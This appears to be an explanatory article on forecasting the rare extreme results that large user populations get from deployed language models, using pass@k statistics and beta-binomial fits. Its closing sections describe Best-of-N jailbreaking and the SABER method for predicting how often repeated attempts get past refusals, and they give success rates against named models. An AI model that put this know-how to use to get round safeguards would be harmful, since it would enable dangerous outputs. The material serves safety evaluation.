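# Forecasting the best performance a large user population will get from an AI model

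## The problem of predicting the best result from a small test

Before releasing a language model, developers test it on exam questions, programming tasks or forbidden requests and record how often it succeeds or complies. After release, the public makes far more attempts than the testers did, and a few may produce better results than any in the test. The statistical problem is to use the small sample from the test to predict the best result among the public's attempts.

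The extreme result may be welcome, such as a proof nobody had found, or dangerous, such as working instructions for a weapon. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a dangerous case in its research summary *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*. A jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's refusals, fails thousands of times in testing and then works after perhaps a million attempts in public use. If one failure could be catastrophic, passing that test gives little assurance of safety. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in the paper of the same name, write that tests usually use hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in public use process billions a day.

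### What the forecast is about

Best-case deployed capability is the strongest performance any user gets from a released model, given the tools, budget and safeguards that apply. "Best" is judged by the user's own goal, so the term covers a poisoner who gets a usable recipe as well as a mathematician who gets a proof. Best-case capability depends on the users and their circumstances as much as on the model, so it can rise simply because more people use the same model.

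Safeguards can keep users from getting everything a model is capable of. A developer's researchers can switch off the filters and train away the refusals to see what the model can do, but users have to get past whatever safeguards are in place. These may include the model's trained refusals, separate programs that screen queries and outputs, and limits on accounts. A forbidden request therefore succeeds only if the model answers and the answer works. If a model answers one such request in 10,000, and one in ten of its answers would work, an attempt succeeds once in 100,000. A more capable model raises the share of answers that work, while stronger safeguards lower the share of requests that get an answer. A tester who sees only failures cannot tell whether the safeguards or the model's limited ability is keeping the success rate low. For a permitted task, such as making a program run faster,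 safeguards hardly matter, and results depend on the model's skill, tools and budget.

A query is the text a user gives the model, and different users may write different queries for the same task. An attempt is one run of a model on a task, from the first query to the final output. It may take a few seconds, or hours if the model works through many steps with software tools. The success probability, p, is the chance that one attempt with a fixed query or task produces the result in question.

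That probability is often neither zero nor one, because a language model normally picks each piece of text at random from a distribution it has computed, so the same query can lead to different outputs. Jones and colleagues call p the query's "elicitation probability" and found many queries for which it was above zero but below 1%. Even queries that the model refused on most runs sometimes produced useful instructions when the researchers repeated them often enough.

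Forecasters also have to decide what counts as success. In most of their experiments on dangerous substances, Jones and colleagues computed the probability that a model would produce one particular harmful sentence, or a telling keyword within it, because a computer can do this in a single pass. They concede that this probability may not match the real likelihood of useful instructions. A model can word the same instructions in many ways, and it can mention a keyword without giving instructions that work.

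### From one attempt to many

Suppose that every attempt has the same success probability p and that attempts are independent, so the result of one has no bearing on the next. One attempt fails with probability 1 - p. Two attempts both fail with probability (1 - p) × (1 - p), and k attempts all fail with probability (1 - p)^k. In every other case at least one of them succeeds, so:

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 - (1 - p)^k

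When p, the chance of success on each attempt, is small, the chance that all k attempts fail is very close to e^(-pk). This chance therefore depends almost entirely on pk, the expected number of successes.

Suppose a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding at a task on each attempt. A test of 1,000 attempts has about a 1% chance of producing at least one success, so about 99 out of 100 testers would report that the model never succeeded. In a million attempts with the same model, the expected number of successes is ten, and the chance of seeing none is about 1 in 22,000. It takes roughly 69,000 attempts to have an even chance of at least one success, and roughly 300,000 to have a 95% chance.

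Testers usually have many tasks and report pass@k, the expected share of tasks solved at least once in k attempts each. To compute it from known success probabilities, they apply the formula to each task and average the results. At k = 1, pass@k is the ordinary test score, and how fast it rises from there depends on how the success probabilities are spread across the tasks. A high pass@k helps users only if they can recognise a right answer among the k attempts.

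### Four different "best results"

People who talk about the best or worst a model will do in public use may have any of four numbers in mind.

One quantity to forecast is the chance of at least one success. When n queries have different success probabilities p_1 to p_n and each gets one attempt, this chance is 1 - (1 - p_1)(1 - p_2)…(1 - p_n), which Jones and colleagues call the aggregate risk. A second is the number of successes, whose expected value is the sum of the p's. A third is the highest success probability of any single query, which Jones and colleagues call the worst-query risk ("worst" from the developer's point of view). If a task is scored rather than passed or failed, a fourth is the highest score that anyone gets.

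A model's average success rate can be very different from its success rate on its best query. For example, two imaginary models each receive one query from each of a million users. The even model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding on any query. The lopsided model succeeds nine times in ten on one query and never on the others.

| | Even model | Lopsided model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one success | 99.995% | 90% |
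| Expected number of successes | 10 | 0.9 |
| Highest success probability of any query | 0.001% | 90% |

The even model looks worse on the top two rows, but none of the ten users who got the result can reliably get it again. The one user who got it from the lopsided model has a query that almost always works. If that user posts the query on a forum, the number of successes can jump from one to thousands in an afternoon. A developer can fix the lopsided model by finding individual bad queries, but that approach won't fix the even one. Real models also show the even pattern. In experiments with queries about dangerous substances, Jones and colleagues found that the aggregate risk could be high even though no individual query had a high success probability.

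Forecasting the best result on a graded task requires more information than on a yes-or-no task. Suppose one attempt in 100,000 at some programming contest scores above 90 points. In a million attempts, at least one will almost certainly score above 90, but the top score could be 91 or 99. Scoring at least a given mark is a yes-or-no event with its own p, so the independence formula applies to each mark. Forecasting the top score therefore requires knowing p for every mark up to the highest, which means knowing the shape of the distribution's tail, the part that holds its rare, extreme values. The top score is an order statistic, a value identified by its rank in a sample.

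### What a clean test leaves open

A tester does not know p. What the tester has is a record, and for rare results the record often reads: n attempts, no successes. Statisticians have a quick way to turn that into an upper limit, the rule of three. Look for the value of p at which a run of n failures would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 - p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 - p) = ln 0.05, which is about -3. For small p, ln(1 - p) is nearly -p, so p is about 3/n. If p were any larger, more than 95% of such tests would produce at least one success, so a tester who saw none can reject that larger value at 95% confidence.

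With 1,000 failures and no success, the upper limit on the success rate is about 0.3%, and any lower rate remains possible, including zero. At 0.3%, about 3,000 successes would be expected in a million attempts in public use. The test is therefore consistent with both a model that will never produce the result and one that will produce it thousands of times. The rate in the worked example, 1 in 100,000, is well within this range.

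More testing narrows the range slowly. Bringing the limit down to 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 attempts without a success. Promising that the result will not occur at all would take far more. The chance of even one success in a million attempts is below 5% only if p is under about 1 in 20 million, and establishing that takes about 58 million attempts without a success. At any scale, the test has to be almost sixty times as large as the use it is meant to cover.

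No developer can do that for a popular product. A forecast needs either more information from each attempt than whether it succeeded, or an assumption about the shape of the tail beyond the data. Jones and colleagues use both. They measure each test query's success probability, which can be informative even when the query has failed every time so far, and they extrapolate from the highest values.

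### How large the gap is

OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), published in August, puts the number of people using its chatbot ChatGPT at more than 1 billion. A few days earlier, CTV News had reported that OpenAI's billion included users of its other services, such as the programming agent Codex, though ChatGPT made up most of it. By the end of September, OpenAI was claiming more than 1.2 billion weekly users for ChatGPT alone, according to IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026), a Chinese news report on its developer conference.

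Google's numbers are similar. Its *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026) reported 950 million monthly users for the Gemini app and about 22 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) a minute through the interfaces that other software uses to call Google's models. Rijo (2026) reported in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* that by late October the app had passed a billion users and the traffic had reached nearly 32 billion tokens a minute.

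Estimating the number of attempts from counts of users or tokens takes some guesswork. At 10,000 tokens per attempt, 32 billion tokens a minute would be enough for 3.2 million attempts a minute, but at a million tokens per attempt, which a long job by an agent might use, it would be enough for only 32,000. Counts of messages are a closer measure. TechRound reported that OpenAI confirmed in mid-2025 that ChatGPT was receiving more than 2.5 billion prompts a day, which is more than 2.5 million times the number in a test of 1,000 queries. ChatGPT's user base has grown since then.

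Hardly any of those prompts concern a given task, but if one in a million does, that is still 2,500 a day, or more than 900,000 a year, close to the million attempts in the worked example. A result that 99 testers in 100 would have missed becomes close to certain within a year. Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts across gaps of at most a factor of a thousand, because generating millions or billions of queries to check against would have cost too much.

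### Chance and difference

So far p has mostly been a single number. In real use, results vary for two reasons, and a forecasting method has to handle both. The first is chance, since the same query sent twice can succeed once and fail once. The second is that queries and the users who write them differ, so one phrasing or one user's way of working may succeed far more often than another.

Two models can have the same average success probability but differ in how success is spread across queries, and whether a test reveals this difference depends on its design. Suppose that in the first model, one query in a thousand always works and the rest never do. A tester who picks one query at random and runs it 1,000 times has a 999 in 1,000 chance of seeing no success, while a tester who runs 1,000 randomly chosen queries once each has a 63% chance of seeing at least one. If instead every query works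 one time in a thousand, as in the second model, both testers have a 63% chance.

The independence formula still holds, with p as the pool's average, if each attempt starts from a fresh query drawn at random from the same pool in testing and in use. But real users' queries don't come from a tester's pool, and users change with practice. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that more than half of ChatGPT's active users mainly write in a language other than English. In a sample of new accounts, users sent 50% more messages a day after six months than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task. These increases are averages, and the best result may well come from a user far from the average.

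Jones and colleagues distinguish a test that is too small from one made of the wrong queries, and their method addresses only the first problem. It assumes that test queries and public queries come from the same distribution. A trial release to a small group helps make that true until people's habits change. The method also leaves out adversaries who adjust their queries to the model. Someone who has learned from 499 failed queries probably has a better chance on the next one than on the first, and a forecast based on the first try will then be too low. The forecast can also be too high, for example when a million people paste the same useless jailbreak from one web page, because they are repeating one query rather than exploring new ones.

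## How success grows with repeated attempts at the same tasks

A developer who can't run a million attempts at a task can run a hundred, plot pass@k for every k up to 100, and extend the curve. The forecast's accuracy then depends on the guess about the curve's shape. Since 2024, researchers have explained what produces that shape and tested several ways of extending the curve, mostly on tasks that a computer can mark right or wrong.

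### Measuring pass@k

The obvious way to measure pass@10 is to make ten attempts at each task and count the tasks with at least one success. This is noisy, because each task contributes only a yes or a no. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used a steadier method to test Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs. They made n attempts at each task, with n at least as large as k, and counted the successes, c. They then worked out how often a random choice of k attempts from those n would contain only failures. If C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, the estimate for one task is:

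estimated pass@k = 1 - C(n - c, k) / C(n, k)

Suppose a task gets ten attempts and two succeed. Of the 252 ways to choose five of the ten attempts, 56 contain only failures, so the estimate of pass@5 is 1 - 56/252, or about 78%. Averaging these estimates over all tasks gives pass@5 for the whole test. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the test would approach the true value.

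Chen and colleagues show that putting the observed success rate into the independence formula gives an estimate that is too low on average. With a rate of 2/10 and five attempts, the formula gives 1 - 0.8^5, or 67%. The bias arises because (1 - p)^k, the estimated chance that all k attempts fail, curves upward as a function of p, so guessing p too low raises it more than guessing p too high by the same amount lowers it.

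Chen and colleagues made 200 attempts per task, which let them estimate pass@k, the share of tasks solved at least once in k attempts, up to k = 100. Codex solved 28.8% of their 164 short programming tasks with one attempt and 70.2% with up to 100.

The estimator works only for k up to n, because it requires choosing k of the n attempts. For larger k, no formula based on the number of successes in n attempts can give an unbiased estimate. The average value of any such formula is a polynomial in p of degree at most n, while the chance of k failures in a row, (1 - p)^k, has degree k, so the two can't match at every p. Estimating success beyond n attempts requires an assumption about the tasks that have not yet succeeded.

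### Ten thousand attempts per task

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) made this measurement at a much larger scale in *Large Language Monkeys*. They gave models up to 10,000 independent attempts at each task, always with the same query and settings. The tasks included school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH), programming contests (CodeContests), formal proofs (MiniF2F-MATH) and repairs to real software (SWE-bench Lite). They stopped at 250 attempts for the software repairs, where each attempt is a long exchange between the model and its tools.

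Some of the largest gains came from weak models:

| Model and tasks | Solved with one attempt | Solved with many attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, programming contests | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 attempts) |
| Pythia-160M, competition mathematics | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 attempts) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, software repairs | 15.9% | 56% (250 attempts) |

With repeated attempts, a much weaker model solved more of the software repairs than the best system of the time, which solved 43% with a single attempt. For mathematics, though, Brown and colleagues counted a task as solved if any attempt reached the right answer, whether or not a user could have told which attempt was right.

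The curves were also smooth, and many of them fitted a simple formula:

pass@k ≈ exp(a × k^b)

Here a and b are negative numbers that depend on the model and the tasks. As k grows, k^b shrinks towards zero and pass@k approaches 100%. Brown and colleagues call this an exponentiated power law. In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. In this case, each doubling of k multiplies the logarithm of pass@k by 2^b.

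Brown and colleagues also found that models from one family had curves of much the same shape, shifted sideways when the number of attempts was plotted on a logarithmic scale. Raising success from one level to another took roughly the same multiple of attempts for a small model as for a large one. If that held in general, a developer could learn the shape from a cheap model and apply it to an expensive one. But the formula fitted some curves badly, most visibly Llama-3-8B-Instruct's on formal proofs, and they say it is less exact than the laws relating a model's performance to its training computation. They had no explanation for why the formula should hold.

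### Exponential on each task, a power law on average

A power law is surprising here because, on a single task, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 - p)^k, which falls exponentially. If p, the chance that one attempt succeeds, is 1%, every further 100 attempts cut the remaining chance of failure by almost two thirds. Under a power law, the chance of failure falls much more slowly, because each further cut of the same proportion requires multiplying the total number of attempts by the same factor.

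In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) described and solved this puzzle. They first checked the exponential against Brown and colleagues' records for 128 mathematics tasks and a separate set of repeated jailbreak attempts on 159 forbidden requests. It held for each task and each request, but the average over tasks still followed a power law for most models.

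The two facts are consistent because tasks differ in difficulty. Let p be the model's probability of solving a task on a single attempt. After k attempts, the model has almost certainly solved the tasks with p well above 1/k and almost certainly has not solved those with p well below it. The failure rate, meaning the expected share of tasks still unsolved, is therefore roughly the share of tasks with p below 1/k. As k grows, the unsolved tasks are increasingly the hardest ones, so the average curve depends on how many tasks there are at each value of p close to zero.

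Schaeffer and colleagues turned this into a theorem. Let f(p) be the density of success probabilities across tasks, so that the area under f between two values is the share of tasks between them. Suppose that near zero f(p) behaves like C × p^(b - 1), where b and C are positive constants. Then for large k:

-log(pass@k) ≈ C × Γ(b) × k^(-b)

The gamma function, Γ, extends factorials to fractions, and here it only contributes a constant. In this formula b is positive, the opposite sign from Brown and colleagues' b.

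To see why, start with the failure rate, which is the average of (1 - p)^k over all tasks:

failure rate = ∫ (1 - p)^k f(p) dp

When k is large, only very small values of p contribute to this integral, because any other task has almost certainly had a success. For small p, (1 - p)^k is close to e^(-kp) and f(p) is close to C × p^(b - 1). Substituting u = kp takes k out of the integral:

∫ e^(-kp) × C × p^(b - 1) dp = C × k^(-b) × ∫ e^(-u) u^(b - 1) du = C × Γ(b) × k^(-b)

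Finally, when the failure rate is small, -log(pass@k) is nearly equal to it, which gives the theorem.

Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse, under mild conditions on how regular the density is. If the average follows a power law with exponent b, the density near zero must behave like p^(b - 1). So extending a power law to a million attempts means making an assumption about how many tasks have success probabilities around one in a million, although a small test may not contain any successes on those tasks.

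When researchers tried to jailbreak Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, the failure rate fell faster than any power law. This exception supports the explanation because every forbidden request in that experiment succeeded within the permitted number of attempts, so no group of very hard requests slowed the fall in the average failure rate.

### An example with numbers

The beta distribution is a convenient way to describe how success probabilities vary. It covers values between 0 and 1, and its density is proportional to p^(α - 1) × (1 - p)^(β - 1), where α and β are its two parameters. Near zero, the second factor is close to 1, so the density has the form the theorem requires, with b = α. The mean is α/(α + β).

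The failure rate after k attempts then has a closed form, which *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) derives:

failure rate = B(α, β + k) / B(α, β)

B(α, β) is the beta function, the integral of p^(α - 1) × (1 - p)^(β - 1) over p from 0 to 1. For large k, the ratio falls in proportion to k^(-α).

If α = 0.3 and β = 3, the average success probability is 0.3/3.3, or about 9%. The table compares these tasks with a hypothetical set in which every task has a 9% success probability.

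| Attempts per task | Solved, tasks vary as Beta(0.3, 3) | Solved, every task at 9% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 37% | 61% |
| 100 | 66.6% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 83% | practically 100% |
| 10,000 | 92% | practically 100% |

One attempt per task isn't enough to distinguish the two sets. After 100 attempts per task, a third of the varied tasks remain unsolved, compared with almost none of the uniform ones. About 37% of the varied tasks have a success probability below 1%, and about 9% have a probability below 1 in 10,000. Each tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the unsolved share of the varied set by about 10^(-0.3), or roughly one half, so a million attempts per task would still leave about 2% of the set unsolved.

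Assuming that every task has the average success probability can cause errors just as large with real models. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) used 99 programming tasks and 16 models to predict the share of tasks that a model would pass on all five runs. Assuming one common probability gave an average error of about 34 percentage points. A regression on the other models' results reduced this to 2.89 points, and a beta-binomial model had an even smaller average bias. These results are good evidence that success probability varies between tasks, but rather weak evidence that a beta distribution describes the hardest tasks, because the share passed on all five runs depends on the easy ones.

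### Four faults in fitting a line

Most early forecasts came from drawing a straight line through measured pass@k values with both axes on logarithmic scales, where a power law appears straight. In *Efficient Prediction of Pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) find four faults in this method.

Ordinary regression treats the points on the graph as independent measurements, but they all come from the same attempts. On any task with at least one success and one failure, the estimate at one value of k determines the estimate at every other value. Fifty points along the curve therefore provide far less evidence than fifty independent measurements would.

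Some points are also less reliable than others. On a task with success probability p and n attempts, the variance of the estimate is p(1 - p)/n at k = 1 and (1 - p)^n - (1 - p)^(2n) at k = n. With p = 1% and n = 100, the standard deviation is about 1 percentage point at k = 1 and 48 points at k = 100. Simple regression gives both points the same weight, even though the right-hand end of the curve, which matters most for a forecast, is the noisiest.

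A third difficulty is that some sets of tasks may not follow a power law, as with the jailbreaks of Llama 3 8B.

The fourth is that a power law may apply only at values of k larger than the test reaches. Kazdan and colleagues describe a failure rate that is the sum of two power laws, a large one that shrinks quickly and a small one that shrinks slowly. Suppose the failure rate is 0.9/k^0.5 + 0.02/k^0.1. At 100 attempts the first term is 9% and the second about 1.3%, so a fitted line mostly follows the first. At a million attempts the first term is 0.09% and the second is 0.5%. A forecaster who extended only the first term would underestimate the failure rate by a factor of more than six.

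Kazdan and colleagues' comparison is a little unfair to Brown and colleagues. Kazdan and colleagues tested a line relating the logarithm of pass@k to the logarithm of k. A rising line of this kind eventually passes 100%, and in their tests it often did. Brown and colleagues' own formula levels off at 100%, so it doesn't have this problem. The first two faults apply to both methods, because both fit a curve to a series of overlapping estimates.

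### Fitting the tasks' distribution instead

The alternative is to estimate how success probabilities vary across tasks and compute the curve from that. Schaeffer and colleagues sorted tasks into bins by observed success rate and found the distribution that best matched the number in each bin. On artificial data where the power law's true exponent was known, their estimate of it had about a tenth of the relative error of line-fitting. Line-fitting would have needed between 100 and 10,000 times as many attempts to be as accurate.

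Kazdan and colleagues dropped the bins and worked with the raw counts. Suppose a task with success probability p gets b attempts. By the binomial formula, the chance of exactly s successes is C(b, s) × p^s × (1 - p)^(b - s). Since p is unknown, they average this over a beta distribution. Multiplying by the beta density only changes the exponents, to p^(s + α - 1) × (1 - p)^(b - s + β - 1), and the integral of that expression is another beta function:

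chance of s successes in b attempts = C(b, s) × B(s + α, b - s + β) / B(α, β)

This is the beta-binomial model. Multiplying these chances over all tasks gives the likelihood, which is the probability of the whole set of results for a given α and β. A computer searches for the α and β that maximize the likelihood, and putting them into the failure-rate formula gives a forecast of pass@k for any k. SABER, a method for forecasting jailbreak success, starts from the same distribution.

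This model needs no special treatment for tasks with no successes. Zero successes in 20 attempts is weaker evidence of difficulty than zero in 2,000, and the formula accounts for the difference. Tasks can therefore receive different numbers of attempts, which makes Kazdan and colleagues' second improvement possible.

That improvement is to send each new attempt to the task with the fewest successes so far. Ties go to the task with the fewest attempts, and any remaining ties are broken at random. The first attempts therefore cycle through all the tasks. Once a task has been solved, it gets no more attempts until every other task has also been solved, so most of the budget goes to the hard tasks. Easy tasks need fewer attempts because knowing whether one has a success probability of 25% or 75% makes almost no difference to a forecast of pass@1,000.

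For a simpler estimator, Kazdan and colleagues derived the ideal division of attempts, in which each task's share is proportional to the square root of p × (1 - p)^(2k - 1). That expression is largest at p = 1/(2k), or 1 in 2,000 when k is 1,000. Tasks much harder than that should get few attempts, because they will almost certainly remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts whatever their exact probability. A tester doesn't know p in advance, and the rule can't distinguish a hard task from an impossible one, so it spends attempts on both. The rule still comes closer to the ideal than dividing attempts equally, though it makes little difference when nearly all the tasks are hard.

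Choosing tasks by their past results doesn't bias the fit. The choice depends only on results already in the record, so it multiplies the likelihood by a factor that doesn't depend on α or β.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Kazdan and colleagues tested the methods on existing records of 10,000 attempts at each of 100 to 200 tasks from competition mathematics, programming contests and AdvBench, a set of forbidden requests. They used each method to forecast pass@k from a small part of the record, for numbers of attempts well beyond those in that part, and compared the forecasts with the full record. In their main illustration, each method had a budget of 10,000 attempts in total, or about 80 per task for a set of 128.

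The straight line did worst and often forecast success rates above 100%. The binned method consistently underestimated success at large k, but Schaeffer and colleagues had designed it to find the exponent and never used it to forecast pass@k. The beta-binomial model with the hardest-task rule gave the most accurate forecasts on all three sets of tasks, and for some AI models its mean squared error was less than a tenth of the other methods'.

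An experiment on artificial tasks separates the effects of the two improvements. Kazdan and colleagues drew success probabilities evenly between 0 and 1 for 64 tasks, allowed 256 attempts in all, and forecast pass@1,000. The figures below are typical errors in percentage points, calculated as the square roots of their mean squared errors.

| Method | Equal attempts per task | More attempts on hard tasks |
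|---|---|---|
| Binned beta fit | 17 points | 5 points |
| Beta-binomial fit | 0.4 points | 0.2 points |

The beta-binomial model had an advantage here because an even spread is a beta distribution with α = β = 1. Success rates on real tasks may not follow a beta distribution.

In *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, Singh and Singh (2026) tested how well a beta-binomial model forecasts the share of tasks still unsolved after 1,000 attempts. They took four of Brown and colleagues' records and calculated the results that 64 attempts per task would give on average, which removes the noise of a real test. They then fitted the model to those results. Nearly all the remaining error in the forecasts comes from the beta distribution having the wrong shape.

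| Tasks and model | Unsolved after 1,000 attempts, from the full record | Beta-binomial forecast | Forecast divided by record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics, Llama 3 8B | 6.6% | 8.7% | 1.33 |
| Competition mathematics, Llama 3 70B | 3.0% | 4.3% | 1.43 |
| Programming contests, Llama 3 70B | 68.1% | 72.3% | 1.06 |
| School mathematics, Llama 3 70B | 0.21% | 0.001% | 0.005 |

The model's forecasts of success were 1 to 4 percentage points too low on the first three sets, which is respectable for a forecast to almost 16 times as many attempts. On school mathematics the error was only 0.2 points, but the actual unsolved share was about 200 times the forecast. Even on the lowest plausible reading of the record, it was more than 85 times the forecast.

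The cause was a single task that Llama 3 70B solved 13 times in 10,000 attempts, while it solved every other task in the set more than 20% of the time. A smooth beta curve fitted to the easy majority assigns almost no probability to a task this hard. This matters to a developer who wants to predict when the model will solve the hardest task, but can be ignored by one who only wants the average score.

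Even the full record doesn't fully determine the share of tasks that would remain unsolved. On programming contests, 87 of the 140 tasks had no success in 10,000 attempts. If all 87 have a success probability of exactly zero, 71.3% of tasks would be unsolved after 1,000 attempts. The 68.1% in the table is the estimate if each of them has a small chance of success instead. The forecast of 72.3% is 1.0 percentage point above the first figure and 4.2 points above the second.

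### How far the data reach without an assumption

Singh and Singh also asked what can be learned from the counts without assuming a beta distribution, a power law or any other shape. Making n attempts at each task reveals only the averages over tasks of p, p², and so on up to p^n. The failure rate after k attempts depends on averages up to p^k. When k is larger than n, two distributions can share the first n averages, and so produce identical test results, but have different failure rates after k attempts.

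One example uses two imaginary sets of tasks, with 64 attempts per task. In the first set, success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the failure rate after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), a power law. In the second, the probabilities take only a limited number of carefully chosen values, and the failure rate eventually falls exponentially. Both sets give exactly the same distribution of successes in 64 attempts, so adding attempts on each task would distinguish them, but adding even a million more tasks would not.

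The uncertainty depends heavily on n, the number of attempts sampled per task. For Llama 3 8B on competition mathematics, results from 16 attempts per task are compatible with between 0.09% and 16.8% of tasks remaining unsolved after 1,000 attempts. For Llama 3 70B, the range is 0.003% to 7.6%. With 64 attempts per task, the ranges shrink to 6.6%–6.8% for the 8B model and 3.1%–3.2% for the 70B model.

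Those narrow ranges assume that the tester knows the distribution of counts exactly, as if the test contained an unlimited number of tasks. With about as many tasks as the real set and 16 attempts on each, Singh and Singh's guaranteed 95% interval for Llama 3 8B ran from nearly zero to 42%. They deliberately used a crude method based only on the share of tasks with no success. A better method, which they have not yet carried out, would narrow the interval.

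*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) shows the same limit on individual tasks. A task with a success probability of 1 in 1,000 and one with a probability of 1 in 100,000 each have at least a 77% chance of showing no success in 256 attempts. Over 4,096 attempts, the first has a 98% chance of at least one success and the second a 4% chance. The paper tried to forecast the effect of two training methods on pass@4,096 from 256 attempts per task. For one method, the forecast was a gain of 1.2 percentage points and the result was a loss of 0.3. For the other, the forecast was a loss of 0.3 points and the result was a gain of 0.8. The paper recommends trusting the forecasting model up to about the number of attempts in the test and sampling further before making claims far beyond it.

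That is stricter than Kazdan and colleagues' results would suggest, partly because the acceptable error depends on the size of the effect being studied. An error of 2 points is small when pass@k rises from 9% to 90%, but too large when the effect of interest is half a point. None of these tests extrapolates as far as a developer must to get from laboratory testing to public use. Kazdan and colleagues had 10,000 attempts per task to check against, so they could not measure success probabilities much below 1 in 10,000. They note that leading developers have to forecast several orders of magnitude further, though with far more attempts to work from. Their tests also use the same records of models from 2024 and earlier as Singh and Singh's, so the agreement between the two on the average size of the errors is weaker evidence than agreement between independent results would be.

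### Fresh draws from a fixed probability

All these forecasts assume that attempts are independent and that each has the same non-zero probability of success on a given task. Brown and colleagues made that true by design, since the model had no access to its earlier attempts. They suggest that letting a model learn from earlier attempts, or from the error messages its programs produce, would improve results. Users who let a model do either will probably get better results than the curve predicts.

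The probability p also depends on how the test is set up. Singh and Singh point out that it changes with the query, the limit on answer length and the program that marks the answer. It also changes with the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each piece of text. For one of the models Chen and colleagues tested, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for 100 attempts, because more varied answers are individually worse but more likely to include a good one. A developer who measures pass@1 at 0.2 and extends the curve from there will miss what users can get at 0.8.

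The beta distribution also gives no weight to a success probability of exactly zero, so its forecast of pass@k approaches 100% as k grows, however hard the tasks are. Kazdan and colleagues also tried a version that treats a share of the tasks as impossible.

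## Extrapolating jailbreak success rates

Forbidden requests are a good test of forecasting because researchers can make thousands of attempts at each request and check a forecast against the results. An attempt usually takes only one short query and one short answer. The forecasts are also useful because a user needs only one successful attempt to get working instructions. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes et al., 2024) found that success rates on forbidden requests kept climbing as the number of attempts grew.

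The usual measure is the attack success rate at N (ASR@N), the share of forbidden requests that a model answers at least once in N attempts each. It is pass@k with forbidden requests as the tasks. A judge, usually another language model, classifies each output as a success or failure.

### How SABER makes a forecast

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced SABER, a method for forecasting ASR@N from a much smaller test. The tester makes n attempts at each request, counts the successes and fits the beta-binomial model from the previous section. For large N, the model's failure rate is close to c × N^(-α), where c is a constant and the fitted parameter α describes how many requests have success probabilities near zero.

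The version that did best in most of their tests avoids estimating c. The failure rate after n attempts is about c × n^(-α), and the tester has already measured it. Dividing the failure rate at N by the one at n cancels c and leaves:

ASR@N = 1 - (1 - ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

Suppose a model answers half the requests within 100 attempts each, so ASR@100 is 50%. If α = 0.4, making ten times as many attempts multiplies the failure rate by 10^(-0.4), or about 0.4, so ASR@1000 is 80%. If α = 0.2, the multiplier is 0.63 and ASR@1000 is 68%. ASR therefore grows faster when α is larger, although one passage in the paper mistakenly states the opposite.

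### How accurate it was

Feng and colleagues used 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of forbidden requests. They combined two models (Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini), three attack methods (here called A, B and C) and two judges. For each of the 12 combinations, they made 10,000 attempts at every request, drew 100 per request at random as the small test, and forecast ASR@1000 from these.

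SABER's forecasts were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points (the mean absolute error), compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline. The paper's introduction gives 1.25, but its abstract gives 1.66, which matches the average of the 12 errors in its results table. The table below includes the two least accurate forecasts, both for method B against GPT-4.1-mini.

| Attack method, model and judge | Actual ASR@1000 | SABER | Baseline |
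|---|---|---|---|
| B, GPT-4.1-mini, general-purpose judge | 88.6% | 82.5% | 67.0% |
| B, GPT-4.1-mini, HarmBench judge | 92.6% | 89.4% | 77.2% |
| C, Llama 3.1 8B, HarmBench judge | 98.7% | 96.4% | 86.5% |
| A, GPT-4.1-mini, HarmBench judge | 75.2% | 74.3% | 63.4% |

The baseline is easy to beat because it puts each request's observed success rate into the independence formula, so a request that failed all 100 times is forecast never to succeed, however many more attempts are made. SABER's small average error is also partly due to the choice of cases. In eight of the 12 combinations the actual success rate was above 92%, so a forecast could overestimate it by less than 8 points. For method C against Llama, an error of 2.3 points means that SABER forecast 3.6% of requests would go unanswered when the actual figure was 1.3%.

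Nine of the 12 forecasts were too low, which is the worse direction for a safety forecast to err. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their method tends to do this. The lowest actual ASR@1000 was 72%, so none of the tests involved a model that almost always refuses, which is the case a developer would most like to forecast.

Within those limits, the method worked well. When it was fitted to only 40 of the 159 requests, its average error rose to 2.9 points. Feng and colleagues also used the formula in reverse to estimate, from 200 attempts per request, how many attempts would bring the success rate to 95%. Their three published estimates were 466, 382 and 197, compared with true values of 484, 320 and 223. The beta distribution passed their statistical checks in nine of the 12 combinations, failed in two and was marginal in the one with the largest error.

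### When the weaker method overtakes

Method A did better than method B on a single attempt against GPT-4.1-mini, as scored by the HarmBench judge, but B was ahead by the fifteenth attempt. The fitted parameters, α = 0.16 and β = 0.44 for method A and α = 0.37 and β = 2.14 for method B, explain the change. The first four rows below come from putting these parameters into the beta-binomial model, and the last row is what Feng and colleagues measured.

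| Attempts per request | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 15% |
| 5 | 43% | 38% |
| 15 | 52% | 56% |
| 100 | 65% | 77% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 75% | 93% |

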